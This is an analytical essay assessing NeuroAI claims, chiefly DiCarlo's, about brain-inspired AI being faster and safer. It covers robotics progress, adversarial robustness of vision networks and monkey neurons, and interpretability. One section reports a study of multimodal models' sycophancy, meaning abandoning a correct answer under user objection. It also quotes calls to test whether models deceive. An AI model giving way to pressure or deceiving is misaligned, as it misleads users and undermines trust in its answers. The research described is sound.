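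The Bitter Lesson doesn't fully apply to NeuroAI, though. Sutton argues against building in human knowledge by hand, such as rules about how to play chess. A learning method taken from the brain could be as general as any other and benefit as much from bigger computers. Reinforcement learning, the field Sutton helped to found, drew a good deal on studies of animal learning. Patel himself thought AI could gain from studying how the brain learns from few examples, and he suggested using large maps of neural responses to help train vision systems.

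Zador also made concessions in an interview with Paul Middlebrooks, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (2024). He called transformers "almost a counterexample" to NeuroAI's successes, because they look very little like anything he expects to find in the brain. He credited their success to how well they suit current graphics chips. He also admitted that, until the week he tried ChatGPT, he had insisted that no language model would be any good without "grounding", meaning some connection to physical experience. Earlier models failed when he asked what was wrong with making shoelaces from uncooked spaghetti, but GPT-4 could explain the problem at length.

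### The reply from energy, learning and physical skill

NeuroAI's supporters now base more of their case on what AI still does badly. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation held a workshop on the field with about seventy researchers and programme managers. In the workshop's full report, also called *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body, partly because every agreed example of it has one. This is weak evidence, because until recently there were no candidates without bodies.

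A shorter paper from the workshop, which DiCarlo did not co-write, makes a better case. In their October draft of *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) accept that scaling may continue to produce gains, but they think it is unlikely to close three gaps by itself: AI struggles with the physical world, mostly stops learning when training ends, and uses too much energy and data.

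Zador, Fellous and colleagues estimate that training a frontier language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years, so one training run uses as much energy as about 14,000 brains do in growing to adulthood. But a company trains the model once and then copies it. If 100 million people use it, the training energy comes to 500 watt-hours per person, about what one brain uses in a day. Running the model takes additional energy, which could be decisive for a battery-powered robot.

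The authors want chips that compute only when a signal arrives, as neurons do, and that store information where they process it. Engineers probably have a clearer reason to imitate this than any other part of the brain's design. But there may be a trade-off, if Hinton is right that the digital design, which uses more energy, is what allows perfect copies of a model.

Zador, Fellous and colleagues point out that the brain learns through separate systems that work at different speeds. The hippocampus records an episode after one or a few exposures, while the cortex learns the general pattern slowly, partly through replay during sleep. Movement also relies on fast and slow systems. When the head turns, a reflex steadies the eyes within about 10 milliseconds. If new glasses make the reflex inaccurate, the cerebellum corrects it over hours or days, then passes the correction to the fast circuit.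 Most deployed AI has nothing comparable. Engineers give models longer inputs and access to stored documents, which Zador, Fellous and colleagues regard as workarounds.

Their account of the history is less convincing than their list of gaps. They present the attention mechanism in transformers as an insight that engineers took from a specific finding in neuroscience. The 2023 paper had called such mechanisms only "loosely inspired" by the brain, and Zador played down the connection further in his remarks to Middlebrooks.

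### AI progress since 2018 as a test

In his November 2022 talk, DiCarlo repeated much of his 2018 list of human abilities and said that AI systems at the time lacked them. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four weeks later.

Most of the list is now out of date. AI systems communicate fluently in language and write poems on request, though the poems can express a system's feelings only if it has any. They can answer questions about what a character in a story mistakenly believes. As Zador, Fellous and colleagues acknowledge, language models now solve open problems in mathematics. Mathematics is therefore no longer an example of something only brains do, although these problems differ from the mathematics used for bridges.

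These gains came mainly from transformers, enormous amounts of data and bigger computers. If the 2018 race was between reverse engineering the brain and engineering that ignores it, the second approach has won on language and mathematics. DiCarlo's essay promised that new work on the brain would bring such advances faster, but engineers built these systems without waiting for that work. He could fairly reply that transformers are still neural networks, so they owe something to neuroscience.

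They also count against the 2023 paper's claim about the order of the work. AI reached research mathematics before it could reliably tie a rubbish bag, so a machine evidently doesn't need to acquire sensorimotor skill for itself first. Such skill may still have helped indirectly, since the people who wrote the training text had bodies, and Hassabis thought that AI gets some grounding through human feedback.

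Navigating new situations is the item on the list that has held up best, but machines are improving quickly even there. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It learned from practice by taking notes, the kind of workaround that Zador, Fellous and colleagues consider inadequate.

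Real objects are harder to handle. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), described a test in which models control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. It could unfold a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

Success also depends on the robot's hands. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for the robot-control model that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. A robot with simple grippers succeeded in 89.6% of precise insertion tasks and 74.2% of general pick-and-place tasks. One with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts.

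New findings about the brain don't seem to have driven much of this progress. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, a company that evaluates robots, ranks two general language models above every system designed specifically for robot control, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026), Kai Williams recounts that OpenAI promoted the first Astra model for its skill with computers. An employee then connected it to a cheap robot arm, and after five tries it produced an impressive painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. OpenAI may have included robot data in Astra's training, but the result still looks like general ability carrying over to robots.

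Touch provides a more direct test. Zador, Fellous and colleagues say human hands are so adaptable partly because of the dense sensors in the fingertips, about 240 per square centimetre. The creator of a set of challenges for humanoids expected robots to need force sensing to insert a key and spread peanut butter. But he told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that robots from the company Physical Intelligence had done both using vision alone, apparently by training on more demonstrations.

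The NeuroAI paper also recommends that engineers design a robot's body and controller together, as evolution did. Yet Google DeepMind (2026) said that one of its July models could adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. The company combines a reasoning model with models that control movement, which resembles the brain's layered control. But roboticists have built layered controllers since the 1980s, so the resemblance doesn't show that the company drew on neuroscience.

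None of these robots has passed an embodied Turing test, and unfolding a T-shirt is much simpler than raising young, so neuroscience could still help close the remaining gaps. But scaling was expected to work least well for physical skill, which has improved a great deal without much help from neuroscience.

### From the race to "not an AI effort"

DiCarlo's emphasis has moved away from the race. In 2018 he wanted brain science to guide engineers, and he said the race's winner would lead the economy of the future. By the 2024 workshop, he was describing what the National Academies call an "AI-forward" strategy, the build-first method behind his vision models. Most of the help was now going from AI to neuroscience. He warned that brain science departments that didn't embrace AI engineering might be left behind.

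In January 2026, DiCarlo told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that the Quest is "not an AI effort" but a human intelligence effort that uses the tools of engineering. Some of this change may reflect his audience. In the 2018 essay, he asked government, philanthropists and industry for money to win a race. The 2026 article celebrated a gift from David Siegel, who says there that he doesn't care whether the research has commercial applications. Siegel had said on the 2023 panel that he wasn't sure understanding intelligence would lead to better AI, and that it didn't matter to him.

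DiCarlo still expects brain research to produce AI that will "work a lot better in a human world", and he predicts that advances in understanding human intelligence over the next decade will "reshape what we call AI". This claim is easier to defend than the 2018 version because it doesn't require brain science to produce any advance first. It is also harder to test, unless he says which abilities he expects AI to gain only through brain research.

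## Safety, policy and the study of AI systems

In his 2018 essay, DiCarlo suggested that reverse engineering the brain could be a faster and "safer" route to AI, but he gave almost no argument for the claim about safety. In the version that MIT School of Science republished, he came closest when he remarked that brain-inspired algorithms had helped self-driving cars process their surroundings "safely and efficiently".

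"Safer" could mean that AI built this way makes fewer strange errors, that its values are closer to human ones, or that people can inspect it more easily. DiCarlo's laboratory has run experiments on the errors, but he has mostly just made remarks about values and inspection.

### Fewer strange errors

The strange errors come from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to cause a large change in a network's response. *Neuroscientists find a way to make object-recognition models perform better* (Trafton, 2020) described changes that a person would barely notice but that could make a network mistake a cat for a tree.

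These attacks work because an image contains so many numbers. A unit might add up all 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224-pixel image, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every value by 0.001 in whichever direction raises the total. Nobody would see the difference, but together the shifts would add about 1.5 to the unit's output. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the output by about 0.004.

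In 2020, Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques, DiCarlo and colleagues tried to make networks harder to fool by adding a simulated V1 as the first stage. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes how this stage works. Its weights are fixed rather than learned. Its 512 channels detect stripes of various widths and orientations, which the team chose from measurements of real V1 neurons. The original version also added random noise like that of real neurons. Networks with this stage resisted adversarial attacks better than the same networks without it.

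Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, asked which part of the design mattered. They tested ordinary image damage, such as noise and weather effects, rather than adversarial attacks. A network whose filters had the same mix of properties as V1's was 7.85% more robust, in relative terms, than a standard network. When they spread those properties evenly over the same range, robustness fell by 8.72%, to roughly the standard network's level. Both versions lost some accuracy on undamaged images. Marques helped lead both studies, so this wasn't an independent check. It is still better evidence for DiCarlo than the history of AlexNet, because the improvement depended on detailed brain measurements rather than a general idea about the brain.

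MIT News' *When computer vision works more like a brain* describes how DiCarlo's group then turned to IT, at the other end of the ventral stream. They trained a network to recognise objects while making one of its layers respond as much as possible like neurons in monkey IT. This network matched the IT neurons of a second monkey, whose recordings had not been used in training, better than a similar network trained without brain data. It also identified more images correctly under adversarial attack, though stronger attacks still fooled it.

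### The fragility of monkey neurons

These results suggest that primates are hard to fool because their neurons are robust, so a network with similar units should be hard to fool too. DiCarlo's own laboratory cast doubt on this explanation by attacking neurons in monkey IT, as reported in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022).

Nobody knows the weights in a monkey's brain, so the team couldn't calculate the best attack directly. Instead, they fitted a network to predict the responses at 21 recording sites, used it to design a perturbed image for each site, showed the images to the monkey, and retrained the network on the results. They repeated this over six days, and the smallest perturbations had 2.7 times as much effect on the last day as on the second. They measured each site's sensitivity like this:

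sensitivity = largest change in response that a perturbation of size ε can cause ÷ typical variation in response across ordinary images

They calculated ε by squaring the change in every colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values from 0 to 1, so the size of that change is √3, or about 1.73. People found a perturbation of size 1 nearly impossible to spot. When the team asked them whether two images were identical, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

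Units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites. But units in two networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which engineers add perturbed images to the training set, were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's neurons. The gap between these two networks and the neurons may be bigger than measured, because attacks designed with an imperfect model of the monkey can only show the minimum sensitivity of its neurons. With a perturbation of about size 4, a site responded on average as strongly to pictures from its least preferred category as it normally did to its favourites. At size 10, the sites fired about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for their favourite categories.

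This finding is consistent with the earlier experiments. IT is steadier than an ordinary network, so copying IT should make the network steadier. But the finding limits how much engineers can expect to gain from copying IT, because they had already matched its stability, unit for unit, with a training method that uses no brain data. Guo and colleagues concluded that the general belief that imitating primate neurons will produce robust AI "might not be well founded".

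That left unexplained how monkeys see so reliably with such sensitive neurons. Guo and colleagues suggested that primate vision may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain corrects errors by combining many neurons. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) replied in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that the result is a paradox only if a few neurons carry an object's category. An image designed to mislead one site need not mislead the whole population of neurons. The monkey only had to keep its gaze steady, so the experiment couldn't show whether it ever mistook one object for another.

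McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, applied adversarial attacks to models of the human brain. They fitted 14 standard networks to brain scans, and the resulting models predicted the scans about equally well. But perturbations too small for people to see drastically changed the models' predictions, and an attack on one model often had little effect on another. The predictions of networks with adversarial training changed much less. Researchers can therefore use such attacks to distinguish models with nearly the same alignment score.

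However, McNeal and Ratan Murty assume that real brain responses hardly change under such perturbations. Most of their perturbations were of size 5, and Guo and colleagues had already greatly changed the responses of IT sites with smaller ones. The assumption may still hold for scans, which average over huge numbers of neurons, but researchers would have to show the images to people in a scanner to test it.

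### Robustness and human judgement

A network that resists adversarial attacks doesn't necessarily see as people do. Hoak and colleagues compared 118 vision models in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Shah, Singh and colleagues report in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (2026) that Hoak's team found more human-like models tended to be more robust, but the link depended on how the team measured human likeness. Qian and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks much more like one another but no more like monkeys' brains.

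Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with 60 people. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks disagreed. For example, one network might favour "lion" and the other "garbage truck". Ten people chose between the two labels for each picture. Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

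The networks scored near 50% partly because of the test's design. Exactly one of the two networks can agree with any given answer, so the pair's scores on those pictures must average 50%. But a network with human-like categories could have consistently outscored its partner, and none did. Reznik and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison by testing 17 robust networks that had played no part in creating the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

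The likely reason is that adversarial training only controls how a network treats images very close to its training images, not where it draws the boundary between categories such as lions and garbage trucks. Reznik and colleagues chose networks for their robustness, not their resemblance to the brain. A network trained on IT recordings might do better, but its resistance to attacks wouldn't be enough to show that.

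### Human ethics and human failings

In his 2022 talk, DiCarlo said that studying human intelligence leads his group to study human ethics and how it arises. He contrasted this with a standard AI approach, which might need to "bolt on some ethics".

Ethics is part of human intelligence, but a faithful model of how people make moral judgements would also reproduce their favouritism, self-deception and cruelty. DiCarlo's IT-trained network tended to fail on the same images as people, which is a strength in a model of vision. A model of moral thinking that failed where people fail might be equally good science, but it would be a bad choice to run a hospital. Someone would have to decide which human tendencies to keep, and that seems close to adding ethics as a separate step.

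A more modest version of the idea is plausible. If scientists understood how children come to care about fairness, engineers might be able to use a similar process to train AI. DiCarlo's vision models can't help with that yet.

Shah and colleagues tested 12 models that handle both images and text to see whether those with more brain-like vision were better at resisting social pressure. They measured sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer because the user objects. A model's overall alignment with human brain scans didn't significantly predict its sycophancy. Models that better matched the early visual areas, V1 to V3, tended to be less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.44, but 12 models is a very small sample. The team also tested each of six brain regions against each of five kinds of pressure, and only one of the 30 combinations was statistically significant, no more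 than the one or two expected by chance.

### Neuroscience methods for inspecting AI

On the 2023 panel recorded by CBMM, David Siegel suggested moving some neuroscience work to AI systems, since they are much easier to probe than brains. He said that if researchers can't understand a transformer, they will find the brain almost impossible to understand.

Hassabis told the panel that AI researchers should now use neuroscience's methods of analysis. He said the field was "really lacking in our understanding of these systems", praised Chris Olah's research at Anthropic on how networks represent information, and called for a hundred times more work like it. He also wanted rigorous tests of whether a model can deceive, and early access to large models for independent academics.

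When the chair asked the neuroscientists present to respond, he called on someone named Jim, probably DiCarlo. Jim welcomed the support for benchmarks but talked about using AI to generate hypotheses about the brain. DiCarlo usually emphasizes this too, and he inspects networks mainly to learn about brains rather than to check whether AI is safe.

Ankit Patel thought engineers no longer needed neuroscience experiments to build powerful AI, but he was more hopeful about using neuroscientists' skills to explain it. According to the National Academies, he told the 2024 workshop that studying how simple networks learn could someday lead to tools that audit an AI system's decisions or trace an error to its cause. His plan depends on how well small models can stand in for large ones, which he wasn't sure about.

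Sutskever told the 2023 panel that neural networks are probably too complex for a theory as precise as those of physics, though he expected less exact theory to remain useful. Jonas and Kording's work on the microprocessor suggests that even full access to a network doesn't guarantee an explanation.

Experiments on behaviour may be more useful in the short run. Hassabis agreed with an audience member that AI needs psychophysics, the controlled testing of perception that psychologists do with people and animals. Such tests can reveal problems that engineers would miss if they relied on standard robustness scores. In Reznik and colleagues' study, those scores didn't predict how well the 17 extra networks agreed with people.

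### Risks, regulation and national competition

In 2022, DiCarlo named privacy invasion, bias, job losses and weaponisation as risks that his field shares with AI. He said the knowledge behind several possible harms could also bring benefits. Reading minds could invade privacy but also help carers understand what people need. Enhancing intelligence worries some people, but the same science could help with learning disabilities. Machines might replace workers but could also take over jobs that nobody wants. He offered no matching benefit for bias or weapons. The possible benefits are a reason to continue the research, but they don't settle who should be allowed to use the results.

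DiCarlo didn't mention people losing control of AI, or AI pursuing goals its makers never intended, in the 2018 essay, the 2022 talk or his 2024 workshop slides. The subject did come up in the 2023 panel at the centre he co-directed, where Sutskever said that companies would build AI smarter than people and that they needed to make it safe and well disposed towards humanity.

At a public event in February 2026, described in FABBS's *AI’s Emerging Role in Cognitive Memory*, DiCarlo said that writing had freed people from memorising large amounts of information, and that AI might similarly free them for higher-level thinking. The cognitive scientist Robert Goldstone was more worried, citing research in which people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of them and felt less ownership than people who wrote unaided. This is a problem for DiCarlo's comparison, because a language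 model can do a person's thinking, not just store it as a notebook does.

In his slides for a 2024 workshop, DiCarlo advised, "Be careful and thoughtful about AI regulation", but he didn't name any rule he supported or opposed. He was probably thinking of rules that might hold back research. Jonathan Cohen of Princeton had warned the same workshop that regulators would take a growing interest in work at the border of neuroscience and AI, and he asked for rules that wouldn't inhibit it. DiCarlo disclosed research funding from Google and IBM, among others.

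DiCarlo warned in 2024 about departments being left behind, and in his slides he applies the warning to nations. The warning about nations recalls the race in his 2018 essay. It fits poorly with the promise of a safer route, since a country afraid of losing a race has a reason to cut corners on safety.

DiCarlo also argued that brain scientists need access to highly capable AI systems to use as models of the brain. For vision, this argument is less convincing than it used to be, because the most accurate networks are no longer the most brain-like. Access matters more for studying the AI systems themselves. Shah and colleagues had to limit their sycophancy study to models with public weights, none larger than 10 billion parameters, because the companies behind systems such as GPT-4V and Gemini don't let outsiders inspect the models' internals.
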